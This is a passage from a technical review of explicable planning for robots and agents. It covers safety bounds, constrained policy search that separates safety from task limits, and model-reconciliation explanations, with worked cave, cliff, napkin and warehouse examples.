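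The same trade-off appears in work outside the group that developed explicable planning. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) give the agent a model of the observer with the same structure as its own model but different probabilities. The agent tries to keep the two models close through its behaviour or by communicating. Since their structures match, it can compare any part of them directly, such as the goals or plans.

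Persiani and Hellström tested part of this design with an agent that walked through tunnels, collecting rewards on cells of one colour and avoiding obstacles. They added a weighted term for how clearly each action revealed which colour the agent was seeking. This term rewards legibility, not explicability, but its weight works in the same way. As the weight rose from 0 to 5, the legibility measure increased from 0.30 to 0.51, while the share of tunnels the agent completed without hitting an obstacle fell from 99% to 87%. They could measure the added collisions after running the agent, but the weight did not limit them.

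Kulkarni and colleagues' planner did include such a limit. It discards any plan whose cost in the agent's own model exceeds a maximum, but they set this maximum high in the car test so that the search would cover the most explicable plans.

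## The view that expectations should be met only within a safety limit

Kulkarni and colleagues used a cost limit mainly to keep their search manageable. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni and colleagues replace the weight between the two returns with a similar limit, so the agent may conform to the human's expectations only through policies that remain good enough in its own model.

### The safety bound

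The designer chooses a number δ, greater than 0 and at most 1, which Hanni and colleagues call the safety bound. A policy π is acceptable if, from every state s, its return in M_R satisfies

V^π(s) ≥ δ · V\*(s)

where V\*(s) is the best return that any policy can achieve from s in M_R. Among the acceptable policies, the agent looks for the one with the highest return in M_R^H. With δ = 0.9, it may give up at most a tenth of what it could have earned. With δ = 1, it may choose only among policies that are equally good in M_R, so the human's expectations can do no more than break ties.

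Hanni and colleagues require the bound to hold from every state because a run may begin anywhere. The limit also applies at each step, so whatever state the agent reaches, the rest of its policy must be worth at least δ times the best it could still achieve.

Unlike the weight λ, the bound doesn't depend on the scale of the human's rewards. It also means the same thing whichever way the human is wrong, since it always caps the agent's loss as a share of the agent's own return. Whether that cap keeps people safe depends on Hanni and colleagues' explicit assumption that unsafe behaviour has a low return in M_R.

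### Why standard methods do not apply

The usual framework for maximising one quantity while keeping another within a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to an MDP and sets a maximum for each. Hanni and colleagues note that their problem takes this form if the human is right about the dynamics and the discount factor, and wrong only about the reward.

Standard methods, such as linear programming, fail if the human is wrong about the dynamics. The variables in the linear program are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state. The return and the cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the program can maximise the return while limiting the cost. However, the same policy produces different frequencies under different dynamics. A robot that walks along the cliff never visits the cliff cells in M_R, but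 often ends up in them in M_R^H. The program would therefore need a set of variables for each model, and a constraint that both sets come from the same policy. A linear program cannot express this constraint because it equates ratios of the variables.

### Why there may be no single best policy

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is best from every state. A safety bound removes this guarantee, because meeting the human's expectations in one state can leave too little of the safety margin to meet them in another.

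Suppose a robot has to cross two rooms, and in each it can take either the direct route or the route the human expects.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, value in M_R | 10 | 10 |
| Expected route, value in M_R | 8.5 | 9 |
| Direct route, value in M_R^H | 4 | 6 |
| Expected route, value in M_R^H | 10 | 10 |

With δ = 0.9, the robot must earn at least 18 from the first room onwards and at least 9 from the second. It can take the expected route in one room, for a total of 18.5 or 19, but not in both, because the total would then be 17.5. Taking that route only in the first room gives a return in M_R^H of 16 from the first room onwards and 6 from the second. Taking it only in the second room gives 14 and 10. The first policy is therefore more explicable if the robot starts in the first room, and the second policy is more explicable if it starts in the second.

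The solution is therefore a Pareto set, which contains every acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy dominates. One policy dominates another if its return in M_R^H is at least as high from every state and higher from at least one. Someone still has to choose a policy from the set.

### Ruling out actions

The number of policies grows very quickly with the number of states. The small cliff grid has 16 states in which the robot can act and four actions in each, so there are 4¹⁶ policies, or about 4.3 billion. Hanni and colleagues reduce this number by removing actions that no acceptable policy could contain.

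Let Q\*(s, a) be the return in M_R if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The planner keeps the action only if

Q\*(s, a) ≥ δ · V\*(s)

Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and then acting optimally, so no policy that takes a in s can achieve a higher value from s. If Q\*(s, a) is below the bound, every policy that takes a in s breaks the bound there. The rule therefore never removes an acceptable policy.

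The rule can leave unacceptable policies in place, as in the example of the two rooms, where each expected route passes the test alone but the combination fails. Hanni and colleagues adapted the rule from work by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, who used the stricter threshold 1 − (1 − γ)(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 0.999. It is meant to provide a guarantee for the worst case, but it can also remove acceptable policies, including ones the human would most expect.

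### The exact search

Hanni and colleagues considered starting from the policy the human most expects and improving it in M_R until it met the bound. They rejected this approach because it can miss members of the Pareto set. Their exact search begins at the other end, with the optimal policy in M_R, and makes it gradually worse:

1. Take an acceptable policy and change its action in one state to another of the remaining actions, provided that the new action is no better in M_R.
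2. Calculate the new policy's return in M_R from every state. If it is below the bound anywhere, discard the policy and do not search beyond it.
3. Otherwise, keep the policy as a starting point for further changes, and compare its returns in M_R^H with those of the best policies so far. Drop any policy that another dominates.
4. Continue until there is nothing left to change.

Once a policy breaks the bound, the search can discard the whole branch below it. Each change further down the tree either lowers the return in M_R or leaves it the same, so every policy there breaks the bound too.

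The search must also reach every member of the Pareto set. Hanni and colleagues prove that it does by working backwards from an acceptable policy. If the policy differs from the optimal one in several states, switching at least one of those states back to the optimal action will not lower the return in M_R, since otherwise the optimal policy would not be optimal. The new policy is still acceptable and has one fewer difference. Repeating this step gives a path back to the optimal policy, where the search starts, without ever breaking the bound. The search can follow that path in reverse.

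### The greedy search and where it can stall

When any one policy from the Pareto set is enough, Hanni and colleagues offer a faster greedy search. It also starts from the optimal policy in M_R, but keeps only one policy at a time. It goes through the states and accepts a new action if the human would consider it at least as good as the current one and the bound still holds everywhere. It stops when a full pass changes nothing.

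Hanni and colleagues state that this search always ends in the Pareto set. Their proof supposes that the search stops at a policy outside the set. Some acceptable policy must then dominate that one, and the dominating policy must contain at least one action that the human would prefer even as the only change. They conclude that the search would have made that change instead of stopping. But they check the bound only for the dominating policy as a whole, while the search checks it after every change. If one change breaks the bound and a second would repair it, the search may never make either.

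This can happen even in a problem with two states. A delivery robot may start in a hall or a yard. From the hall, it can deliver a parcel through the front door or the side door. From the yard, it can climb steps to the hall at a cost of 50, or use a ramp at a cost of 51. The ramp leads directly to a back entrance where the delivery is worth 97, but the human believes it leads to the hall. The front door is worth 100 in both models. The side door is worth 90 in M_R and 110 in M_R^H.

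| Policy | M_R, from hall | M_R, from yard | M_R^H, from hall | M_R^H, from yard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front door, steps | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Side door, steps | 90 | 40 | 110 | 60 |
| Front door, ramp | 100 | 46 | 100 | 49 |
| Side door, ramp | 90 | 46 | 110 | 59 |

With δ = 0.9, the robot needs a return of at least 90 from the hall and 45 from the yard. The greedy search starts with the front door and the steps. The human would prefer a change to the side door, but changing only the door lowers the return from the yard to 40, below the bound. Changing only the steps to the ramp is acceptable, but looks slightly worse to the human. The search therefore stops where it began. But the side door and the ramp together are acceptable, and the human prefers them from both the hall and the yard, so the claim that the greedy search always reaches the Pareto set is false as stated.

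The exact search finds this policy because it accepts the ramp whether or not the human likes it. A greedy search that stalls still satisfies the safety bound, since it checks every policy it adopts. But it loses explicability, and here the robot doesn't conform to the human's expectations at all, even though it could.

### Results on the cliff and in the cave

Hanni and colleagues ran both searches on a laptop. The larger cliff and the wumpus cave have far too many policies for either search, so they grouped similar states into 10 clusters for the cliff and 15 for the cave, and made all the states in a cluster share one action. The guarantees then hold only if those states should share an action. The table gives some of their results for the searches with unsuitable actions removed.

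| Domain | δ | Policies evaluated, exact | Minutes, exact | Size of Pareto set | Policies evaluated, greedy | Minutes, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cliff | 1.00 | 256 | 0.3 | 1 | 9 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff | 0.95 | 2,816 | 1.7 | 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Small cliff | 0.90 | about 149,000 | 90.3 | 3 | 19 | 0.01 |
| Large cliff | 0.95 | 1,677 | 18.2 | 3 | 30 | 0.4 |
| Large cliff | 0.90 | 2,060 | 25.0 | 2 | 27 | 0.4 |
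| Wumpus cave | 0.95 | 13 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Wumpus cave | 0.90 | 729 | 42.1 | 197 | 5 | 0.2 |

A looser bound can make the exact search much slower. On a grid of 20 cells, the search takes less than two minutes at δ = 0.95 and an hour and a half at δ = 0.90. Removing actions helps most in the cave, where it cuts the number of policies at δ = 0.90 from about 24,000 to 729. The greedy search takes less than a second on the small cliff, so it is more practical than the exact search despite the gap in its proof.

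On the cliff, the resulting policies keep the robot away from the edge, but not as far away as the human would like. The three policies in the small grid's Pareto set at δ = 0.90 differ widely in their returns in M_R^H from the start cell, which are 37.1, 28.8 and 13.6. The third belongs to the set only because it does slightly better from a few other cells. Hanni and colleagues picked the first because they preferred simple paths with few turns, while the greedy search returned the second. If a robot always starts in the same cell, a designer could compare only the returns from that cell.

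In the cave at δ = 0.90, the agent collects both coins but takes a longer path that keeps it further from the wumpus. This is a compromise between the risky walk that is best in M_R and the human's preference for leaving with one coin. Hanni and colleagues chose this policy from the 197 that the exact search found because it had the greatest average distance from the wumpus, so the bound alone did not produce the compromise. The greedy search had no such rule, but its path also stayed clear of the wumpus most of the time.

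### The napkin and the vase

In the napkin experiment, changing δ changed what a physical robot did. In M_R, the best plan is to pick up the napkin and put it next to the vase, away from the user. With δ = 0.85, the robot picked up the napkin, drove its base around the obstruction to get closer to the user, and put the napkin beside her plate. With δ = 0.80, it first moved the vase out of the way and then delivered the napkin to the same place.

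Both plans satisfy the user's expectation about where the napkin should go and avoid the direct reach that would certainly knock over the vase, but they are not equally safe. In the robot's model, an attempt to move the vase succeeds with probability 0.9, fails harmlessly with probability 0.05 and tips the vase over with probability 0.05. The looser bound therefore allows a plan with about a one in twenty chance of the accident the robot was supposed to avoid.

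The user doesn't think the vase is in the way, so she has no reason to expect the robot to move it. The method also doesn't favour the safer plan when two plans look equally good to the human, because it uses M_R only to test whether a policy meets the bound, not by how much.

### What δ = 0.9 allows in the worked example

The three plans in the simplified cave test the bound in both directions of error. In case A, the best return in M_R is 130, so an acceptable plan must return at least 117. In case B, the best return is 100, so the minimum is 90.

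| Case | Plan | Return in M_R | Acceptable? | Return in M_R^H | Real chance of an encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Direct path | 130 | Yes | 67.7 | 0 |
| A | Detour | 122 | Yes | 99.8 | 0 |
| A | Leave at once | 100 | No | 100 | 0 |
| B | Direct path | 67.7 | No | 130 | 27% |
| B | Detour | 99.8 | Yes | 122 | 10% |
| B | Leave at once | 100 | Yes | 100 | 0 |

The agent takes the detour in both cases. In case B, the bound keeps the agent off the direct path, as intended. The human expects that path, but it is the most dangerous of the three.

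The bound can rule out a plan whose return is low for reasons other than danger. In case A, it rules out the plan the human expects, which is to leave at once. That plan is safe, and it falls below the bound only because the agent forgoes a coin. The same problem arises in the full cave, where a bound of 0.9 excludes the human's preferred trip because, before discounting, it is worth only 81% of the best one.

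The reverse error is more serious. In case B, the detour easily passes the bound because its average return is only 0.2 below the best, yet it carries a 10% chance of an encounter that leaving at once avoids entirely. Only a δ above 0.998 would exclude it. Under the bound, a high chance of a coin can offset a small chance of disaster, at a rate set by the reward function. If the penalty for an encounter were 200 instead of 100, the detour would be worth 89.8 and would fail at δ = 0.9. A designer who relies on the bound therefore has to weigh the penalty correctly against the value of the coin.

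### Choosing δ

Hanni and colleagues leave the choice of δ to the designer's experience, but suggest that the designer can often estimate it from the domain. For the small cliff grid, they divide the return of the longest safe detour by that of the edge route, which gives 90/94, or about 0.957. A policy that falls off the cliff earns far less than either, so this bound should allow every safe route and no dangerous one.

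This calculation ignores discounting, as they acknowledge. The detour delays the reward by four steps, which at γ = 0.97 reduces its value by about 11%, so a bound of 0.957 would exclude the detour that the designer used to set it. The method also requires the designer to know beforehand which routes are safe and what they are worth, which is feasible on a grid but much harder in a kitchen.

The ratio also depends on rewards that are the same for every plan. Suppose the agent in case B receives an extra 1,000 points whatever it does. The risks and the differences in return between the plans don't change. But the direct path now returns 1,067.7, which is 97% of the best return of 1,100, so it satisfies the bound at δ = 0.9. Since the human still expects the direct path most, the agent takes it and meets the wumpus in 27 runs out of 100. A large guaranteed reward can therefore allow a seriously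 dangerous plan to satisfy a bound that looks strict.

If the best possible return is negative, no policy can meet the bound. In Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, for example, the best return from the start is −13, but with δ = 0.9 an acceptable policy would need at least −11.7. The rule for removing actions would then remove even the optimal ones. Because the bound must hold in every state, one state with a negative best return is enough to cause this. The problem does not arise in the experiments because their domains give a large reward for success, but many planning problems have only negative rewards.

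A fixed allowance would avoid these two faults. The condition V^π(s) ≥ V\*(s) − 2, for example, works for negative returns, and adding a constant to every plan's return doesn't affect it. On *Cliff Walking*, the player could then take the route one row back from the edge, which scores two points less. A lost coin and a risk of injury would still count as the same kind of loss.

### Separate limits for safety and performance

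In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni and colleagues address this last problem by separating safety from the task. They observe that a person who is unaware of a danger may expect unsafe behaviour, while a risk-averse person who understands the danger may expect so much caution that the agent gets little done. The first person is in case B. The second has no false belief about the danger, but expects the same excessive caution as the person in case A. Separate limits are needed for unsafe behaviour and excessive caution.

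Their example is a self-driving car joining a motorway. The car tries to save energy, but its passenger wants to merge as quickly as possible. A minimum distance from other cars would prevent a collision, but the car could still please the passenger by accelerating and braking hard to use every small gap. If there is also a limit on how much of its own objective the car may sacrifice, it adjusts its speed gently until a larger gap appears.

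The agent therefore maximises the surrogate reward u_H subject to two kinds of limit:

- its expected task return must be at least d₀;
- its expected cost of each safety-related kind, such as time in a dangerous area, must be at most dᵢ.

Both d₀ and dᵢ are plain numbers instead of fractions of an optimum, so a negative return causes no difficulty.

In the simplified cave, suppose that an encounter counts toward a safety limit instead of subtracting points. The designer requires a task return of at least 90 and at most a 5% chance of an encounter. Among the plans that satisfy both limits, the agent chooses the one with the highest return in M_R^H. In case A, all three plans satisfy them, and the agent leaves at once, as the human expects. In case B, the direct path and the detour still earn enough, at 94.8 and 109.8, but both are too dangerous, so the agent leaves at once although the human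 expects the direct path. The agent now conforms unless doing so is dangerous, which δ achieves in case B only if it is almost 1.

Because the policies in this method may choose actions at random, a policy can satisfy a limit on average risk while exceeding that level on some runs. An agent in case B that took the detour half the time and otherwise left at once would have an average encounter rate of exactly 5%, which satisfies the limit, but its risk would still be 10% on the runs when it took the detour.

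### How the agent learns within the limits

The surrogate reward also removes the difficulty of having two sets of dynamics. It already reflects the human's beliefs about the dynamics, so the agent can collect it while acting under the agent's own dynamics. The objective and the limits then refer to one model, so the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP.

Hanni and colleagues simplify the earlier explicability score by leaving out its terms for randomness, because those terms would need their own weights. As a result, the agent no longer tries to match the probabilities that the human assigns to different trajectories. It aims instead for the trajectory that the human finds most likely, which is close to the objective that Gong and Zhang had rejected.

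Hanni and colleagues find a policy by building on a learning method from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). The method improves a policy in small steps and guarantees that the policy nearly satisfies its constraints at every step. This matters for a robot that learns in the real world, where an accident during training is as harmful as one afterwards.

At each step, the method looks for a change x in the policy's parameters that solves

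maximise gᵀx subject to c₀ − b₀ᵀx ≤ 0, c₁ + b₁ᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ ε

Here g, b₀ and b₁ are the directions in which the surrogate return, the task return and the safety cost increase fastest. The number c₀ is how far the task return is below d₀, and c₁ is how far the safety cost is above d₁, so both are negative or zero when the policy satisfies its limits. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the estimates are reliable only near it. H measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's behaviour, and ε is the largest permitted step.

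The original algorithm has an efficient solution for one constraint. Hanni and colleagues derive an efficient solution for two by handling separately the cases where both constraints restrict the step, only one does, or neither does. If an estimation error has made the policy violate a constraint, the agent temporarily ignores the human's expectations and moves back towards the permitted region. They also tried a general-purpose solver, but it did not produce a result in a reasonable time.

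### Tests with separate limits

The first test, PointGoal, comes from a standard set of simulated safety problems. A small robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The simulated user doesn't know that these areas are dangerous but believes that some boxes on the way are fragile. The results of the four agents, averaged over eight training runs where the researchers measured returns, matched their objectives:

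| Agent | What it did |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | Took the shortest path and pushed a box aside |
| Human's expectations only | Avoided the boxes but entered the hazardous areas |
| Weighted sum of the two | Avoided the boxes but entered the hazardous areas |
| Separate limits | Avoided both and reached the goal efficiently |

The three other agents had no information about the safety cost. The test therefore confirms that an agent needs this information, but it doesn't show that this method uses it better than another would. The test also shows that the weighted sum gives no protection against a danger that the task reward doesn't include.

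PointButton is a fairer comparison because every agent in it had a safety limit. The robot has to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. It can press two buttons on the way, and the simulated user expects it to press both. Without a limit on the task return, the agent pressed both buttons and performed poorly on its own task. With that limit set at d₀ = 0, it pressed only the nearer one. A third agent, which maximised a weighted sum of the user's expectations and its task reward, also pressed the nearer button but wandered on the way. The limit on the task return therefore had an effect that the safety limit could not provide. In this test, though, the user was wrong about the robot's aims, not about what its actions would do.

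The final test used a UR5, an industrial robot arm, to pass cups to a person at a table. The user expected the cup near him, but a glass stood in the way. An agent that followed only his expectations knocked over the plastic bottle the researchers had used in place of the glass. An agent with a weighted objective lifted the glass out of the way first. The agent with separate limits pushed it gently aside and then put the cup near the user. Hanni and colleagues prefer the push because it takes fewer movements, but they report no comparison of how likely each method was to tip the glass, which would matter more to the person at the table than the time saved.

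Hanni and colleagues specified the human's beliefs themselves in all of these experiments, including those with the safety bound. In the later experiments, they also assumed that the agent had already learned the surrogate reward. They left a study with human participants for later, so the explicability results measure how well a policy fits the beliefs they specified.

Two limits can also conflict. If no policy is both safe enough and productive enough, the designer has to relax one limit, and Hanni and colleagues describe relaxing the limit on the task return as difficult. They also note that the safety limit applies only on average, so an individual run may still exceed it. As one remedy, they propose future work on shielding, in which a separate mechanism blocks dangerous actions as they arise. Like δ and dᵢ, a shield would rely on some estimate of the real risk, which in these methods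 comes from the agent's side.

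## The view that the human's belief should be corrected

In case A of the simplified cave, an agent that leaves at once, as the human expects, gives up 30 points on every run. If the agent could convince the human that its moves always succeed, the human would expect the direct path, and the agent could take it without looking reckless. Researchers who hold the third view therefore want the agent to keep its best plan and correct the human's belief.

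Sometimes the agent cannot do what the human expects. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti and colleagues describe a search robot in a damaged building. Its commander has an old map and expects it to take a route that is no longer open. Every route the robot can take will look odd on that map, so it has to explain something whichever one it chooses.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

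Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an explanation as a set of changes to the human's belief model. Each change has to bring the belief model closer to M_R, and together they have to make the agent's best plan optimal for the human too. The model reconciliation problem is to find such a set, usually the smallest one:

minimise |E| subject to π\* being optimal in M_R^H + E

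Here π\* is the agent's best plan, E is the set of changes, and |E| is the number of changes in it.

One example is Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, because otherwise it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. Its best plan for moving a block is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, drive and put the block down. The human does not know that the robot must tuck in its arm and crouch before driving, or that tucking makes it crouch, so they see the tuck as a wasted step.

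The robot only needs to tell the human that driving requires a tucked arm. The human's own best plan then includes the tuck, so it matches the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it makes the robot's plan optimal in the human's updated model, even if the human doesn't learn everything. The smallest complete explanation is called a minimally complete explanation, and a list of every difference between the models is called a model patch.

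A minimally complete explanation can stop working when the human learns more. Suppose the human later finds out that Fetch also has to crouch to drive, but still doesn't know that tucking makes it crouch. They will think that the robot forgot a step. A monotonic explanation avoids this because, once the human has it, no further true information can make the plan look wrong. Fetch could give one by saying that driving requires crouching and that tucking makes the robot crouch.

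### The search over models

To find a minimally complete explanation, the planner starts from M_R^H and tries correcting one difference at a time, then two together, and so on. After each set of corrections, it checks whether the agent's plan is now optimal, and the first set that passes is the smallest. To find the smallest monotonic explanation, the planner starts from M_R instead and looks for the largest set of differences that it can leave unexplained.

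Both searches can be slow. Ten differences give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible models, and checking each one may require the planner to solve a new planning problem. In one block-stacking problem, the search for a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

The explanations themselves were often short. Chakraborti and colleagues created human models by deleting random parts of the robot's model in three standard planning domains, with four problems in each:

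| Domain | All differences | Smallest monotonic explanation | Minimally complete explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Deliveries | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 |

This partly answers the objection that explanations overload people. The robot could leave out at least half of the differences in the first two domains, but it had to mention nearly all of them in the third. But real false beliefs are not random deletions, so these figures do not show how much a robot would have to tell a person.

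A short explanation is not necessarily a good one. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a problem can have several minimal explanations, and people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. The method also assumes that the human can work out the best plan in the updated model as well as the planner can. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title, presented such explanations to people in a search-and-rescue experiment.

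### Correcting a belief about chance

In case A, the human believes that p, the chance of an encounter on each step beside the wumpus, is 10% instead of zero. The direct path becomes the best of the three plans once the believed p falls below about 1.75%, so the agent doesn't have to convince the human that its moves never fail. Convincing the human that p is "less than 1 in 100" would be enough, but "less than 1 in 50" might not be, because someone who settled on 1.9% would still expect the detour.

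An explanation also has to address every alternative the human might prefer, including ones they did not have in mind at first. If the human believed p was 4%, they would value the direct path at 103.5, which is acceptable because it is better than leaving at once. But they would value the detour at 113.1 and wonder why the agent had not taken it.

In case B, leaving at once looks best to the human only if they believe p is above about 9.9%, so they must accept almost the whole correction, from zero to 10%, before they agree with the agent's plan. A partial correction still helps, because they stop expecting the dangerous direct path once they believe p is above 1.75%.

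A missing fact, such as whether Fetch needs to tuck in its arm or whether a vase stands in the way, is easier to state than a probability because it is either true or false. A probability can take any value, and the agent also has to say where it applies. An MDP lists the probabilities separately for each state and action, so a human who believes that all the agent's moves are unreliable formally holds thousands of false beliefs in the full wumpus cave.

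*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) extends reconciliation to MDPs. An explanation is a set of parameters, such as transition probabilities, rewards or the discount factor, that the human resets to the agent's values. One message can cover many parameters. In the paper's warehouse example, an employee learns from one sentence that the robot slips with probability 0.25 on grey cells. In the cave example, "my moves always succeed" would correct every false transition probability.

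They also distinguish between explaining a policy and explaining behaviour that the human has just seen. A policy includes instructions for situations that may never arise, such as what to do after a slip, and an explanation of the policy has to make all of them look optimal. An explanation of behaviour only has to make what happened reasonably likely under some policy that is optimal in the updated model. Even this can be impossible, because if the agent has an accident that happens once in 10,000 runs, no true statement about its model will make the accident look likely.

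### A human who is not convinced

A human may not believe an explanation, and claims about probability are hard to check. Someone can watch Fetch once to confirm that it crouches when it tucks in its arm, but one safe step beside the wumpus is very weak evidence, because it would happen nine times out of ten even if p were 10%. After ten safe trips along the direct path, with three dangerous steps each, the human would have good reason to doubt that p is 10%. But if p were 1.75%, 30 safe steps in a row would still happen more than half the time. The human would need to see about 170 safe steps, or 57 trips, before the chance of such a run at that value fell below 5%.

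Suppose instead that the human relies on the agent's word and is partly convinced. They give probability w to the agent's claim that p is zero, and otherwise keep their belief that it is 10%. They then value the plans at

V(direct) = 67.7 + 62.3w

V(detour) = 99.8 + 22.2w

The direct path is better only if w is above about 0.8, so someone who is 75% sure that the agent is right would still find its plan reckless. The reconciliation problem as Chakraborti and colleagues define it cannot represent such a person, because every change in E takes full effect.

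*On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) relaxes part of this assumption. It keeps the agent's knowledge as a set of definite statements but attaches probabilities to what the human believes. An explanation that ignores the human's uncertainty can be wrong or meaningless to them, and may not reconcile their beliefs with the agent's knowledge. These probabilities describe how sure a person is of a statement, not how likely an action is to lead to each outcome, so the method addresses a different problem from a false belief about p.

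Chakraborti and colleagues require every change to agree with M_R, but note that without this requirement, the same search could find false explanations that make a plan look optimal. A person also has good reason to doubt an explanation, because they cannot tell from it alone whether the requirement was applied. They may also know something the agent doesn't, and Chakraborti and colleagues allow for them to reject the explanation and try to change the agent's model instead.

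### Balancing explanation against conformity

An agent can also explain part of the difference and conform to the rest. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti and colleagues have the planner choose the plan π and the explanation E together, by minimising

|E| + α · [cost(π) − cost(π\*)]

The plan must work in M_R and be optimal in M_R^H + E. The weight α sets how strongly the agent avoids a worse plan relative to a longer explanation. At α = 0, it chooses the plan that needs the least explaining. When α is large, it keeps to its best plan and gives the shortest explanation that justifies it. The planner can reuse the results of one search for different values of α.

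The search robot's best route leads through an opening where a wall has collapsed, but to take it, the robot has to tell the commander about three changes to the map. It can instead clear some rubble and take a longer route, which is less efficient but requires explaining only one change. The second option might be better if the radio link is poor or the commander is busy directing the whole operation.

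Chakraborti and colleagues tested the trade-off with 27 people who acted as the commander in an online game. Each saw 12 maps with a planned route and had to judge whether the route was optimal. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and an explanation cost 5. The average cost and explanation length varied as intended:

| Plan | Changes to explain | Plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
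| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the human expects | None | 16 |

The balanced plan needed a shorter explanation than the robot's best plan, but people asked for one about as often, because both plans looked wrong on their map. They asked less often when the plan was optimal on their map, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these remaining requests to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the difficulty of finding the best route even with a correct map.

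The results warrant some caution. The analysis covers 447 problem instances, but 27 people with 12 maps each would produce only 324. Only 25 of the instances involved a balanced plan.

Like the weight λ in explicable planning, α sets no limit on danger. Suppose the agent in the simplified cave can correct the human's belief about p with one message. If α is below about 1/32, the agent in case B takes the direct path just to avoid sending that message. A safety bound of 0.9 would prevent this.

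### Actions that inform the human

People often show others what they can do instead of describing it. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) includes this kind of demonstration in the planning problem. The planner records separately whether each fact about the world is true in M_R and whether the human believes it. It also records whether the agent has corrected each difference between the models.

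Explaining is then an action with a cost, like any other, and its effect is to flip one of these switches. An ordinary action can also flip a switch if the human would learn something by watching it. The agent may take a physical action only if it is possible in M_R and the human, given their beliefs at that point, also thinks it is possible. The planner can therefore use standard methods to decide what to do, what to say and when to say it.

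This guarantees that the human thinks the plan will work, but they may still see a better one. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add a test that rejects a finished plan if a better one exists in the human's updated model.

In their rescue example, a robot has to cross a damaged building. An ordinary move costs 10, going through a door costs 20, and clearing rubble costs 50. If each explanation costs 1, the robot takes its lowest-cost route and first tells the commander that one passage is clear and another is blocked. If each explanation costs 100, it goes through a door that the commander believes is locked. The commander sees it open the door, so the robot only has to explain the blocked passage. If the commander prefers an optimal plan but doesn't require one, the robot takes the same route and explains nothing.

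Sreedharan and colleagues also found that the earlier balancing algorithm can miss the optimal combination of plan and explanation. Their planner solved 39 of 75 problems from five domains within the time limit, while a faster, approximate version of the earlier algorithm solved 22.

All the models in this work are deterministic, so one opened door can be enough to correct the human's belief. If an action could fail, it would have to change the human's belief by degrees, which a two-valued variable cannot represent, and the planner would need to predict the size of the change.

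### False beliefs about continuous change

Some beliefs about dynamics concern how fast a quantity changes. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies reconciliation to hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with continuous change. In the main example, a warehouse robot has to carry a box across a grid without running out of battery. Its charge drains twice as fast on cells where oil has spilled. The human does not know about the oil or some of the obstacles, and expects the robot to reach the goal by way of a charging station, when in fact no plan will work.

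The agent goes through the routes that the human might expect and explains what is wrong with each:

1. It checks whether the route exists on its own map. If an obstacle blocks the way, it tells the human, who then stops considering routes through that cell.
2. If the route exists, it checks whether the battery would last according to the human's own beliefs. If not, the human would not expect the route, and there is nothing to explain.
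3. Otherwise, it checks the route with the true drain rates and identifies where the plan fails.

For the last step, it writes the route as a set of linear constraints on position, time and charge. It then finds an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that cannot all be satisfied at once but could be if any one were removed. In the warehouse, this set identifies the oily cell where the battery runs down too fast.

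Across the warehouse and a second domain about water levels, the agent took 0.2 seconds on average to explain why one route fails. Reconciling the models took about 23 minutes, because the agent had to go through every route the human might expect.

This resembles case B, since the human expects something that the agent's model rules out. But the method relies on the contradiction of an empty battery still driving the robot. A 10% chance of an encounter creates no such contradiction, because every plan in the cave can still succeed. The agent can only show that some of these plans have a lower average return.

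### Explanations in ordinary language

Most of these methods assume that the agent has the human's belief model and both sides describe the world in the same terms. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to avoid both assumptions. The robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why it can't pick up the greenish cup, the language model looks for a matching object and action in the robot's records. It then checks whether the robot knows this kind of object, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has located the object, and whether some condition for the action is missing. The first check that accounts for the problem provides the explanation.

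The robot doesn't need to know everything the user believes, because the user's question shows what they expect. This also keeps the explanation short, but the user has to notice the problem and ask.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It always explained correctly why the robot had not located an object, and it identified a missing condition 79% of the time. Some errors came from names in the robot's records, which listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas". The language model sometimes misread this as an Ikea bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised accuracy to 92%. One of the researchers and the same language model graded the answers, and no users with impairments took part.

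The user can also reject an explanation. If the robot says it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, and the user replies that the door is open, the robot changes its own record and makes the action available. This is useful when the robot's sensors are wrong, and this approach no longer assumes that M_R is always right. But the robot accepts the user's word about such a condition without checking it. If the user is wrong, as in case B, the robot adds their false belief to the model it plans with.

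## The view that the agent should first learn what the human believes

Unlike the wheelchair robot, an agent that conforms or explains usually relies on a ready-made model of the human's belief, M_R^H. If that model is wrong, the agent may conform to or try to correct a belief the human doesn't hold.

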